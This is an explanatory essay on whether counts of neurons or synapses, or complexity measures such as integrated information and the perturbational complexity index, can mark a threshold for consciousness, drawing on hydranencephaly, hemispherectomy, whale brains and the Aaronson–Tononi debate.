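People lose consciousness in dreamless sleep and under general anaesthesia without losing neurons, so a brain capable of consciousness also has to be in the right state to be conscious.

Researchers can examine that state by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and recording the electrical response across the scalp. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes how the response lasts longer, spreads widely and varies from place to place when people are awake, but is brief, local and stereotyped in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics. The perturbational complexity index summarises this difference in one number.

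Dreams make the comparison more convincing. The brain responses of people who are dreaming, whether in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or under the anaesthetic ketamine, resemble those of people who are awake. Dreamers are cut off from their surroundings, much like people in dreamless sleep, so the ability to respond to the outside world doesn't fully explain the difference between the two groups. This evidence depends on what people remember afterwards, and some who report nothing may have forgotten an experience.

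During generalised epileptic seizures, great numbers of neurons fire together, but the person loses consciousness. This is a problem for the idea that the threshold should apply only to neurons that are active at the time.

### Half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes remove a cerebral hemisphere, or disconnect it from the rest of the brain, to stop severe epilepsy. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* discusses adults and children who have had a hemisphere removed, and people born with only one. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) concludes from such operations that patients lose certain information and abilities, but not consciousness itself.

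An average human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so a patient with one hemisphere has about 8 billion. A threshold of 10 billion cortical neurons would exclude elephants, but also many of these patients. Surgeons leave the cerebellum in place, so the whole-brain total falls by only about a tenth.

When surgeons disconnect a hemisphere but leave its tissue in the skull, the neuron count could stay much the same, although many of those neurons no longer affect what the person says or does. No one knows whether an isolated hemisphere could have experiences of its own. Tononi and Koch ask a similar question about patients with one surviving "island" of cortex in a badly damaged brain, and ask how big the island would have to be to feel anything.

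### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, most of the cortex is missing at birth. A stroke in the womb, for example, can destroy the tissue, which the body then absorbs, and fluid fills the space. Some patches of cortex usually survive. Merker's example scan shows remnants at the back and along the midline, with the brainstem and cerebellum intact.

Doctors have often classified these children as being in a vegetative state, meaning awake but unaware. Merker doubted this. He read more than 26,000 messages in an online group for their families and, in October 2004, spent a week with five of the families at Disney World. The children, aged ten months to five years, smiled, laughed and cried, reacted differently to familiar people, and preferred particular toys or tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make noise or used switches to turn on a favourite toy.

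Merker also gives weight to their absence seizures, which are brief lapses of awareness in epilepsy. Parents could tell when a child had "gone" and come back, and a child who was never conscious would have no consciousness to lose. However, the parents saw the children stop responding and start again, which could also happen in a child without experience.

*Consciousness without cortex: a hydranencephaly family survey* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) reports an online survey of 108 caregivers about their children. About 90 of them answered each question.

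| Question about the child | Caregivers answering yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 96% |
| Can hear? | 93% |
| Knows close family members? | 91% |
| Smiles? | 89% |
| Can see? | 31%, and another 39% "sometimes" |
| Says and uses any words meaningfully? | 14% |
| Has ever touched or rubbed a part of the body that hurt? | 9% |

Caregivers know the children far better than a doctor who sees them briefly, but they also have strong reasons to see signs of awareness. The caregivers volunteered through support groups, and 29 of the children had died by the time of the survey. The answers about words suggest either that some caregivers interpreted the children's behavior generously or that some of the children had quite a lot of working cortex.

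Merker doesn't think the remaining cortex explains the children's behaviour. They usually hear well, although the auditory cortex rarely survives, and see poorly, although part of the visual cortex often does. Their hearing is the stronger evidence, because damage to the optic nerve could explain the poor sight. A few children apparently had no cortex at all. *Hydranencephaly* (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014) describes a girl who was still alive at three. Clinicians told Coppola that the girl had no remaining cortex, wasn't in a vegetative state and recognised her mother's voice.

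Brains that lose their cortex before birth may reorganise so that other regions take over some of its work, but animal experiments suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Rats and cats that lost their cortex as adults still ate, learned simple associations and showed what looked like fear and anger. Monkeys did worse. In experiments that Karplus and Kreidl published in 1914, seven monkeys survived more than a day without a cortex, and only one recovered much function.

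The main dispute is over what this behaviour means. In a commentary on Merker's article, Behrendt argues that the children's signs of pleasure could be automatic patterns produced by the brainstem, and cites blindsight as a case of responding without awareness. The philosopher Matthias Michel makes a similar argument in Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* and thinks that even experiencing a dim light would take something like a cortex. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms replies that the evidence for feeling in these children is the same as in a dog or a cat. But dogs and cats have a cortex, which limits the comparison. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who leans towards a cortical explanation, doesn't think there is enough evidence to settle the matter.

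Blindsight is a weaker objection to the children's play than to some of their other behaviour, because people with blindsight don't spontaneously play with toys they can't see. But smiling and crying are among the behaviours most likely to have their own circuits in the brainstem. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes checking whether the children's sleep has phases like REM and non-REM sleep. Finding these phases would be only modest evidence of consciousness, since a brainstem might produce them without producing dreams.

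The children are a problem for neuron counts whether or not they are conscious. A child with an intact cerebellum and almost no cortex could have about 70 billion neurons, four times as many as the accountant, but the accountant is certainly conscious and the child may not be. If such children can't be conscious, 70 billion neurons aren't enough for consciousness. If they are conscious, consciousness requires few cortical neurons, or perhaps none.

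Neither answer rules out that consciousness requires a minimum number of neurons in the brainstem, or in the brainstem, thalamus and cortex together. The accountant, the surgical patients and the children all kept a brainstem, and damage to some parts of the brainstem causes coma. But whether a brainstem lesion causes coma depends so much on its location that the coma cases give little idea of what the minimum would be.

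## Do synapse counts do better than neuron counts?

Synapse counts do only slightly better than neuron counts. They have the advantage of measuring connections, but the estimates are much less precise. In comparisons between species, a synapse total may also reflect little more than how much grey matter an animal has.

If consciousness depends on how neurons work together, the number of synapses is more relevant than the number of neurons. The number of synapses per neuron also varies widely. One neuron may have a few hundred and another 20,000, and children lose a large share of their synapses as they grow up.

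### Counting synapses in tiny samples

The contact area of a typical synapse in the cortex is less than half a micrometre long, so researchers usually need an electron microscope to count synapses reliably. In *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025), Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues examined postmortem tissue from three people's medial entorhinal cortex, an area involved in memory. They used an ion beam to shave off thin layers of tissue and photographed each exposed surface. From the resulting 63 stacks of images, they reconstructed 12,974 synapses in three dimensions. After excluding synapses at the edges of the stacks, they found an average density of 410 million synapses per cubic millimetre.

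All 63 stacks together would fit into a cube about 30 micrometres wide, while the whole entorhinal cortex has a volume of 730 to 1,100 cubic millimetres.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) instead examines one much larger block, about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons had removed it to reach damaged tissue underneath. The team cut the block into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes.

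Nobody could count the synapses in a block this size by hand. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* estimates that searching manually takes about 0.1 hours per cubic micrometre, or 100 million hours for a cubic millimetre. Shapson-Coe and colleagues trained software to do it, and the software found 149.9 million synapses. People who checked a sample found that it had missed 11% of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to. Correcting for these and other errors gave about 153 million synapses, or roughly 9,500 for each of the block's 16,087 neurons.

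Plaza-Alonso and colleagues prefer many small samples from several people because human brains are large and vary a lot. That is a good reason to use their approach for estimating density. A large block is better for tracing which neurons connect to which, but this one came from a single patient. It is about a millionth of a brain, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*.

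### How many synapses are in the human cortex?

Researchers calculate the total number of synapses by multiplying synapse density by the volume of the structure, as they do when counting neurons in slices. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex of five young men, with a standard deviation of about 28 trillion, based on samples from each of four regions. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a rounded figure of 150 trillion.

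People often reach a similar total by multiplying 20 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each, which makes 140 trillion. This doesn't independently confirm the 150 trillion figure, because *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, traces that figure, the neuron count and the 7,000 to the same 2003 paper. The passage it quotes also gives a density of about a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre. At that density, 150 trillion synapses would need only 150 cubic centimetres of cortex, about a quarter of a person's grey matter.

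Estimates of synapse density in human cortex vary ninefold. Sherwood, Miller and colleagues (2020) report one of the lower estimates in *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution*. They stained a protein found in synapses and counted the resulting dots under a light microscope. The highest estimate comes from a 2008 study of temporal cortex, which BioNumbers' *Synaptic density considering all cortical layers* summarises.

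| Source | Human tissue | Synapses per mm³ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | Temporal cortex, with some white matter | about 145 million |
| Sherwood and colleagues | Temporal cortex, upper layers | 362 million |
| Plaza-Alonso and colleagues | Entorhinal cortex | 410 million |
| BioNumbers, women | Temporal cortex | 860 million |
| BioNumbers, men | Temporal cortex | 1,290 million |

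With 600 cubic centimetres of grey matter, the lowest density would give 87 trillion synapses and the highest 774 trillion. The lowest density is certainly too low for grey matter, because it includes white matter, which has few synapses. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues' figure is slightly too high for whole tissue, because they left out cell bodies and blood vessels, which take up 4 to 14% of the volume.

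Some of the remaining variation could come from differences between people. *The Sexual Dimorphic Synapse* describes a study in which individuals differed by a factor of 1.5 to 4. That study also found more synapses in women than in men, the opposite of the 2008 result. But the three people in Plaza-Alonso and colleagues' study had very similar densities, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the average in any layer. This suggests that small samples and differences in method explain much of the disagreement.

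Estimates of the number of synapses in the whole brain are even rougher. AI Impacts describes extrapolating them from the neocortex and notes that a commonly quoted range of 100 to 1,000 trillion has no citation. The popular figure of 100 trillion for the whole brain is lower than both direct estimates for the neocortex alone. *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* (Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues, 2020) combined electron microscopy with genetic labelling to estimate synapses across the mouse brain, but researchers can't label human brains this way.

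### Does consciousness follow the curve in childhood?

Children offer a useful test because their synapse numbers rise and then fall. A 2024 review, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, describes a rapid increase in synapse density around birth that lasts about two weeks in rats, four months in macaques and three years in humans. The number then stays at its maximum until puberty, when it drops markedly towards the adult level. Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in the human frontal cortex and reported in 1979 that their density peaked at about 50% above the adult average.

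Sherwood and colleagues note that the visual cortex has lost most of its surplus synapses by adolescence, while the prefrontal cortex doesn't reach adult levels until a person's twenties.

A peak in density isn't necessarily a peak in the total, because the brain is still growing. A one-year-old's brain is about half its adult size. Even with a density 50% above the adult level throughout the cortex, it would have only three-quarters of an adult's synapses:

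0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

The brain reaches its adult size at age five or six, when synapse density is still high, so a seven-year-old probably has more cortical synapses than an adult.

If more synapses meant more consciousness, people would become less conscious during their teens, when they are losing synapses. But teenagers don't report that their experience is fading, and their reasoning and self-control generally improve. Young children might experience more than teenagers do, perhaps because they take in more of their surroundings at once, but this would need separate evidence. It is also harder to defend because the visual cortex loses synapses years before the prefrontal cortex does, so visual experience should shrink years before whatever depends on the prefrontal cortex.

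The childhood curve is compatible with a threshold, since a seven-year-old and an adult could both be above it. To test a threshold, we would need to know when consciousness begins and how many synapses the brain has at that point, and researchers have settled neither. The curve's shape is also uncertain. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* warns that the methods used to study synapse development have different and sometimes unknown error rates, so curves from different studies are hard to compare.

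### Do bigger brains simply have more synapses?

Sherwood and colleagues compared 25 species of primate, from tarsiers to humans, in two areas of cortex that process vision. The heaviest brain was about 500 times as heavy as the lightest, but synapse density varied only from 195 to 362 million per cubic millimetre and showed no clear relationship with brain size. Neuron density fell as brains got bigger, so the number of synapses per neuron rose, from 671 in one area of a tarsier's cortex to 5,081 in one area of a human's. Humans had slightly more synapses per neuron than expected for a primate of their brain size, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant.

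The team used one animal for most species. They checked the result with an electron microscope in five species and again found no significant link with brain size, though with only five species they could easily have missed one.

*Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* derives a similar pattern from a theory of how brains keep their wiring short. If N is the number of cortical neurons, n the number of synapses per neuron and V the brain's volume, then across mammals

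N ∝ V^(2/3) and n ∝ V^(1/3)

Multiplying the two gives the total number of synapses:

N × n ∝ V

On this theory, a synapse count measures brain volume in different units. Switching from neuron counts to synapse counts would therefore mean going back to brain size, and whales and elephants would again rank above humans.

Synapse density varies more outside primates. The 2024 review gives a range of about 250 million to 1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre across mammals, although differences in method explain part of that range. A mouse's cortex has about 1 billion per cubic millimetre. UChicago Medicine's *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice* reports that neurons in the visual cortex have fewer synapses in primates than in mice, even though primate brains are far larger. A trend among primates is therefore not a safe basis for predicting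 the number of synapses per neuron in a whale.

### What whale neurons look like

Nobody appears to have published a total synapse count for any whale's brain. Glezer and Morgane examined synapses in the visual cortex of a dolphin and a pilot whale in 1990, but data from one area are not enough to calculate a total for the whole cortex.

Some indirect evidence comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its synapses. Many excitatory synapses are on dendritic spines, tiny bumps along these branches. In the human entorhinal cortex, about 60% of synapses are on spines, and nearly all of those spines have just one synapse.

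In *The neocortex of cetartiodactyls*, Butti, Janeway and colleagues (2014) traced 210 stained neurons from one bottlenose dolphin, one minke whale and one humpback whale. Dendrites were longest in the humpback, which had the heaviest brain, and shortest in the dolphin, which had the lightest. In a companion study of giraffes, the same research group found that minke neurons had shorter dendrites and fewer spines than giraffe neurons.

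The result for dendrites is more reliable than the one for spines. The minke's brain went into fixative about 20 hours after death and stayed there for almost three years, and poor preservation can make spines hard to see. Butti and colleagues left spines out of their statistical comparison of whales because staining quality varied. The giraffe tissue was better preserved, which could explain some of its extra spines.

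### Neurons times synapses per neuron

The minke whale shows how much a total depends on the number of synapses per neuron. The calculation is

S = N × k

where S is the number of synapses, N is the number of neurons and k is the average number of synapses per neuron. For the human cortex, 150 trillion synapses and 16 billion neurons give a k of about 9,400. The usual figure of 7,000 belongs with the higher count of 20 billion neurons, and combining it with 16 billion would lose 38 trillion synapses.

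*On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of k and the number of neurons because every synapse joins two neurons. This is right if k includes both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes, but it would be wrong here, where k is the total number of synapses divided by the total number of neurons.

By the fractionator count of Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, the minke's cortical grey matter has 2.7 billion neurons. No one has measured k, so the table tries four values:

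| Assumption about the minke whale | Synapses per neuron | Total | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average as humans | 9,400 | 25 trillion | One-sixth |
| Same as an estimate for one type of large human neuron | 20,000 | 54 trillion | About a third |
| Just enough to equal the human total | 56,000 | 150 trillion | Equal |
| Same synapse density as the average primate | 108,000 | 290 trillion | Almost double |

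The whale could have anywhere from a sixth as many cortical synapses as a human to almost twice as many. This range is far wider than the fourfold disagreement over the minke's neuron count. In the last row, the neuron count doesn't affect the total, which is synapse density times cortical volume. At the same density and volume, a brain with more neurons would have fewer synapses per neuron.

The figure in the last row is probably too high, because sparse neurons with fairly short dendrites leave less room for synapses in each cubic millimetre. But the figure in the first row may be too low, because neurons that are further apart have more synapses each, at least in primates. Measuring synapse density in a few small, well-preserved pieces of minke cortex would narrow the range considerably.

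Birds would probably rank lower by synapses than by neurons. A carrion crow's pallium weighs 4.3 grams. If its synapse density is within the range for mammals, it has between 1.1 and 4.3 trillion synapses, or roughly 1 to 3% of the human cortical total, compared with 4% for neurons. A raven has about as many pallial neurons as a capuchin monkey, but it might have only a quarter as many synapses, because its brain is about a quarter as heavy. If crows are conscious, on these assumptions consciousness can't require more than about 4 trillion pallial synapses.

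### The same number of synapses, wired differently

A synapse count doesn't show how the synapses are arranged. If each of 1,000 neurons receives nine synapses, the total is 9,000 whether the neurons form one network or 100 separate modules of ten. If the cerebellum contributes little to consciousness because its modules work separately, as Tononi and Koch propose, neither a synapse count nor a neuron count would show that separation.

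Synapses are also unequal. In Shapson-Coe and colleagues' block, more than 96% of the connections between a fibre and a neuron had only one synapse, but one pair of neurons shared 53. A total count doesn't distinguish those 53 synapses from single synapses with 53 different neurons. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, synapse size can vary about 30-fold within one area of one animal's cortex, although the average is similar across species. Synapses of similar average size may still differ in strength. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a 2025 review, reports that some human synapses have larger stores of chemical messengers than those in other species.

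General anaesthesia is as much a problem for synapse counts as for neuron counts. Anaesthetics can make a person unconscious within about a minute by changing how synapses and neurons work, while leaving most synapses in place. Patients wake up with their memories and skills, which would be hard to explain if they had lost and regrown trillions of connections. So a synapse threshold, like a neuron threshold, could at most determine whether a brain is capable of consciousness.

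## How do complexity-based theories define complexity?

Complexity-based theories define complexity by how a system's parts interact, not by how many parts it has. A system is complex in this sense if its parts can be in many different states and those states affect the rest of the system. A thousand neurons firing independently are not complex because, although their activity varies a great deal, they share no information. A thousand neurons firing in perfect unison share all their information, but they are not complex either, because together they have no more possible states than one neuron.

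Researchers have turned this idea into several measures. Neural complexity describes patterns in a system's activity, while integrated information (Φ) describes how its parts can affect one another. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is a test that can be used on living people. None of these measures is a count of neurons or synapses, but a system's size still affects its neural complexity and Φ.

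### Neural complexity

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman introduced neural complexity in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They wanted to capture how local brain areas specialise in different things yet work together when an animal perceives and acts. A system scores high on their measure if small groups of its units are fairly independent of one another but large groups are not.

The calculation starts from entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a state is. A unit that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of one bit. The information that two groups of units, A and B, share is

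I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

where H(A, B) is the entropy of both groups together. If knowing the state of A doesn't help to predict the state of B, the result is zero.

For a system of n units, we take every possible group of k units, work out how much information each shares with the rest of the system, and average the results. If M(k) is that average, neural complexity is

C = M(1) + M(2) + … + M(n/2)

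The sum stops at n/2 because splitting ten units into seven and three is the same as splitting them into three and seven.

Here are the results for three systems of four units, each unit being either on or off. In the last system, a and b are independent bits:

| The four units | M(1) | M(2) | Neural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |
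| a, b, "a or b but not both", a | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 bits |

Independent bits share no information, so their complexity is zero. In four copies of the same bit, the state of any group determines the state of the rest, but the two share only one bit of information.

In the mixed system, we can work out any unit from the other three, so M(1) is 1 bit. There are three ways to split the units into pairs. Two of them put one copy of a in each pair, and then each pair fully determines the other, so the pairs share 2 bits. The third split puts both copies of a in the same pair. That pair has only 1 bit of entropy, so it can share only 1 bit with the other. The average is 5/3 (about 1.67), and adding M(1) gives about 2.67.

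The mixed system beats the copies even though both have four units. But size can also raise the score with no gain in variety. Among n copies of one bit, every group shares exactly 1 bit with the rest, so each of the n/2 terms in the sum is 1:

C = n/2 bits

Eight copies therefore score 4 bits. A system of four on-off units can score at most 3 bits, because a single unit can share at most 1 bit and a pair at most 2. A thousand copies score 500 bits, although the whole system has only two possible states.

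Buzzi and Zambotti (2009), in *Approximate maximizers of intricacy functionals*, point out that the 1994 paper didn't compare systems of different sizes. They use a corrected version that adds up the averages for all group sizes and divides by n + 1. The score for n copies is then

(n − 1) / (n + 1) bits

which never reaches 1 bit, however many copies there are.

Even with this correction, larger systems can score higher. Buzzi and Zambotti prove that the highest possible score for n on-off units approaches n/4 bits as n grows. A thousand units could score up to 250 bits with the right pattern of activity, but just under 1 bit if they were all copies of one another. Systems close to the maximum have about half the entropy they would have if all their units were independent. In these systems, most groups of fewer than half the units look random, while most groups of more than half almost determine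 the state of the whole system. The number of units therefore limits a system's complexity, and the pattern of activity determines how close the system gets to that limit.

Neural complexity also can't show whether neurons affect each other, and no correction for size can fix this. Two neurons with no connection between them will share information if the same outside signal drives both.

### How Φ compares a system with its parts

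Integrated information theory avoids this problem because it is based on what would happen if someone interfered with the system. Tononi set out an early version in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) and explained it using a digital camera. A sensor with a million on-off light detectors has 2^1,000,000 possible states, or a million bits of information. But the detectors don't influence one another. Cutting the sensor into a million pieces wouldn't change what each detector does, so the camera integrates none of this information.

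To calculate Φ in this version, we divide a system into two parts, A and B. We replace the signals leaving A with random noise and measure how much information about that noise reaches B. Then we do the same from B to A and add the two results. We repeat this for every way of dividing the system in two and find the division across which the parts affect each other least. This comparison adjusts for the size of the parts, because a single unit can never exchange much with the rest. Φ is the amount of information that crosses the division we find.

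Suppose two on-off units each copy the other's last state. Setting either unit at random fully determines the other's next state, so 1 bit crosses in each direction and Φ is 2 bits. A million such pairs contain two million units, but if no connections link the pairs, the whole collection has a Φ of zero because we can divide it without cutting anything. According to the theory, the collection is a million separate systems with 2 bits each. For the same reason, Tononi and Koch hold that a heap of sand or a group of people has no consciousness of its own, however many grains or people it contains.

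Tononi simulated small networks to show how much the arrangement of connections matters:

| Network | Units | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit connects to a different set of others | 8 | 74 bits |
| Same amount of connection, spread evenly | 8 | 20 bits |
| Same amount of connection, in four separate modules | 8 | 20 bits in each module |
| Three modules with almost no links between them | 24 | 20 bits in each module, 5 bits for the whole |

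The 24-unit network, a simple model of the cerebellum, had three times as many units as the network with the highest Φ, but no part of it reached a third of that Φ. Connections don't guarantee a high Φ either. When Tononi added one unit that sent signals to all eight units of a network with a Φ of 61 bits, the nine units together had a Φ of only 10 bits. The extra unit represented the brainstem's arousal system, which on this account can switch consciousness on without being part of what is conscious.

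The early definition also depends on how we describe each unit. In a network where one neuron's signal outweighs all the others combined, every neuron ends up following that one. With the right connection strengths, Φ is n bits for n neurons if we describe each neuron by its total input, but at most 2 bits if we record only whether it is firing. The network behaves the same way under both descriptions. Tononi's rule was to use whichever description gives the highest Φ, so even this very simple network scores higher as it grows.

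*Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) describes the current version of the theory, which uses two quantities. The first, φs, measures how much a set of units as a whole determines about its own causes and effects beyond what its parts determine separately. It too depends on how strongly the set is connected at its weakest point. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest φs counts as conscious. If there is a "fault line" between modules, each module has a higher φs than the combination, so the combination does not count as conscious.

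Φ now measures how much consciousness that winning set has. It is the sum of the values of all the "distinctions" and "relations" in the set. A distinction is a group of units that has a cause and an effect within the set that its parts couldn't account for separately. Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap form relations.

The possible number of both rises extremely fast with size:

distinctions ≤ 2^n − 1

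relations ≤ 2^(2^n − 1) − 1

Four on-off units can have up to 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations. With five units, the limits are 31 and over two billion. A large system with the right connections could therefore have far more Φ than a small one. But as a system grows, its causes and effects spread over more possible states, which tends to lower φs unless the units interact very effectively.

Tononi and Boly think the back and central parts of the human cortex meet these requirements, because neurons there form a dense lattice. They expect many prefrontal areas to fall outside the conscious set because their local connections are more modular, even if they have at least as many connections. This prediction is controversial, and researchers are still testing it.

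### A magnetic pulse and a compressed file

Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. Even 100 neurons can be split in two in about 6 × 10^29 ways, and the current version of the theory also requires examining every group of neurons within the set that has the highest Φ. PCI is a practical substitute, although Tononi and Boly call it a "crude proxy" for the brain's capacity to integrate information.

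To calculate PCI, researchers send the magnetic pulse into one patch of cortex many times and average the scalp recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out. They then work out which parts of the cortex responded at each moment and write the result as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each part and a column for each moment.

A computer compresses this table much as it would a file. If every part of the cortex responds in the same way, the computer can store one row and an instruction to repeat it. If only a small patch responds, almost the whole table is zeros, which also compresses well. The table is hard to compress only if many parts of the cortex respond in different ways. The researchers adjust the result for the overall amount of activity, so a bigger response doesn't automatically get a higher score.

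PCI uses a pulse because random activity is also hard to compress. If neurons fired independently, the recording would be complicated, but a pulse to one patch of cortex would have little effect elsewhere. PCI is therefore high only when activity is varied and different areas interact.

Tononi and Boly report that PCI was always high in people who were awake or dreaming, and low in dreamless sleep or anaesthesia. Experiments on people with epilepsy suggest why it is low in deep sleep. When researchers stimulated the cortex directly with electricity in awake patients, they set off a chain of responses, each with a consistent timing. During deep sleep, the same stimulus produced a single slow wave, and the neurons then fell silent. When activity resumed soon afterwards, its timing no longer had any consistent relation to the stimulus. In deep sleep, neurons tend to go silent for tens to hundreds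 of milliseconds after they become active, so many different signals have the same result.

To use PCI on people with brain injuries who can't respond, researchers need a cut-off, which they can set using people who are able to say, at the time or after waking, whether they were experiencing anything. If an unresponsive patient scores above the cut-off, their cortex is reacting like a conscious person's, which is good evidence that they may be conscious. A low score is harder to interpret, because the pulse may have landed on damaged tissue while another part of the cortex still works.

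A cut-off found in this way applies to human brains, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other species. The results also fit any theory in which consciousness needs widespread and varied interaction in the brain, so they only modestly support integrated information theory in particular.

### Ten billion neurons in a line

PCI can be a good marker of consciousness in people even if complexity isn't enough to produce consciousness. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that it isn't enough. They claim that for every model of consciousness at the time, someone could design a tiny network that meets the model's requirements but is plainly not conscious.

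Some researchers tie consciousness to recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to the neurons they came from. Two neurons that connect to each other do this. Others tie it to synchronised firing, which takes only three interconnected neurons. A model in which neurons compete and feedback stabilises the winner needs seven.

One answer is that these networks are too small, and consciousness appears once a network has enough neurons. Herzog and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which ten billion neurons form a line, each connected only to its neighbours on the left and right. They see no obvious reason why this line should be more capable of consciousness than a line of three neurons.

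This directly challenges the size-threshold view's claim that having enough neurons is sufficient for consciousness. The line's ten billion neurons outnumber the cortical neurons of a person who has had a hemisphere removed. A longer line would also meet a threshold based on synapses. If each neuron forms one synapse onto each neighbour, a line of 75 trillion neurons has about 150 trillion synapses, as many as one estimate for the human cortex.

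No such line exists, so the argument depends on our judgment about an imaginary case. The reason for that judgment is that adding neurons to the end of a line doesn't give the neurons in the middle any new connections. A supporter of the threshold could reply that it applies only to real brains, which are never wired like this, but they would then be conceding that the wiring is part of what makes a brain conscious.

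Herzog and colleagues use a different network to argue against complexity-based theories. It has nine neurons in three groups of three, with strong connections within each group and very weak ones between groups. They designed it to meet a criterion that Tononi and Edelman proposed in 1998, that consciousness requires a cluster of neurons that interact mainly with one another and have high neural complexity.

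Each neuron can be in any of 2^p states, which we can write as a string of p bits. The three neurons in a group settle on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in the next 50, on the third in the next 25, and so on. The total time is always under 200 milliseconds:

100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2^p < 200

At the end, all three neurons are in the same state, and each shares p bits with the other two. The group's neural complexity is therefore p bits, and p can be as large as we like. Buzzi and Zambotti's correction for size only halves this to p/2.

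Real neurons couldn't do this for a large p. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, and the eighth vote would have to finish in less than that, so a group of real neurons could agree on about seven bits. This limit is a good objection to the claim that nine brain cells could be as complex as a brain. It is a weaker objection to the general argument, because faster artificial units could reach a higher p. If complexity alone is enough for consciousness, what the units are made of shouldn't matter.

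A supporter of complexity could also set a threshold, such as a million bits, and accept that anything above it is conscious. Herzog and colleagues would then ask which measure of complexity the threshold applies to, how high it should be and why. Nobody has derived a value from a theory of consciousness, so it would be as arbitrary as a threshold for neuron count.

### Could a tiny network be slightly conscious?

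The most effective reply is that these networks do have some experience. Tononi and Koch accept that some very simple systems may have a little consciousness. Herzog and colleagues thought this reply led to another problem. Suppose two groups of three neurons each have a tiny consciousness, and someone connects them. Do they become one consciousness, remain two, or form several new ones from different combinations of neurons?

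Integrated information theory gives a definite answer. There is one consciousness if the six neurons together have a higher φs than any smaller set among them, and there are two if each trio has a higher φs than the six together. Tononi and Boly apply the same reasoning to people. They predict that if someone gradually weakened the connections between a person's two hemispheres, one consciousness would suddenly become two after a very small change. This would be very difficult to test.

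Integrated information theory is therefore compatible with the small network argument, which refutes the combination of two claims: that a certain kind of complexity is enough for consciousness, and that no tiny network is conscious at all. Anyone who keeps the second claim has to add a requirement for consciousness beyond that complexity.

In later work, Herzog relied less on intuitions about small networks. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) say a theory should explain cases in which people are conscious of something in one condition but not in another. For example, people can see a briefly flashed arrow on its own, but not if another image appears in the same place immediately afterwards, although the unseen arrow still affects how quickly they respond. Doerig and colleagues also want a theory to cover many such cases. They regard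 a six-neuron model that reproduces how perception switches between two pictures shown to different eyes as a model of that one effect, not of consciousness.

### Would a grid of logic gates be conscious?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for systems that are simple but have an enormous Φ. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he describes a system that stores a list of n numbers and repeatedly multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers. He chose the table so that every part of the new list depends heavily on every part of the old one. Each number can take p values, where p is a prime number much larger than n. Using a definition close to Tononi's early one, he found that

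Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p

Aaronson describes a system that only evaluates a polynomial, a calculation that CD and DVD players use to correct errors. With a thousand numbers that can each take about a million values, the system's Φ is roughly 10,000 bits. He argues that with 10^14 numbers, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain.

One objection is that Φ is a property of physical parts and their connections, not of a calculation. According to Tononi and Koch, an ordinary digital computer would experience almost nothing even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. So a computer that multiplied Aaronson's list wouldn't have the Φ he calculated.

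Aaronson anticipated a form of this objection. He proposed a physical network of simple logic gates, each connected to only a few others, in a pattern that spreads every signal widely, which mathematicians call an expander. The gates could all be XOR gates, which switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If someone objected that signals flow through the network only one way, the output could be fed back in as the next input. Aaronson concludes that although the brain might be an expander, some expanders are not brains.

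Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi agreed that a large enough network of this kind would be conscious. He added that the network didn't need to be an expander, because a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too.

Aaronson points out that a line of the same gates would have a tiny Φ. The difference comes from how many connections we have to cut to divide the system in half:

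| Number of gates | Connections cut in a line | Connections cut in a square grid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 100,000 |

Under the definition Aaronson used, a grid's Φ grows roughly with the square root of its number of gates, so quadrupling the gates roughly doubles Φ. A line's Φ stays about the same regardless of length. Integrated information theory is therefore consistent with the view of Herzog and colleagues about their line of ten billion neurons, but it also implies that size matters a great deal in a network with suitable wiring.

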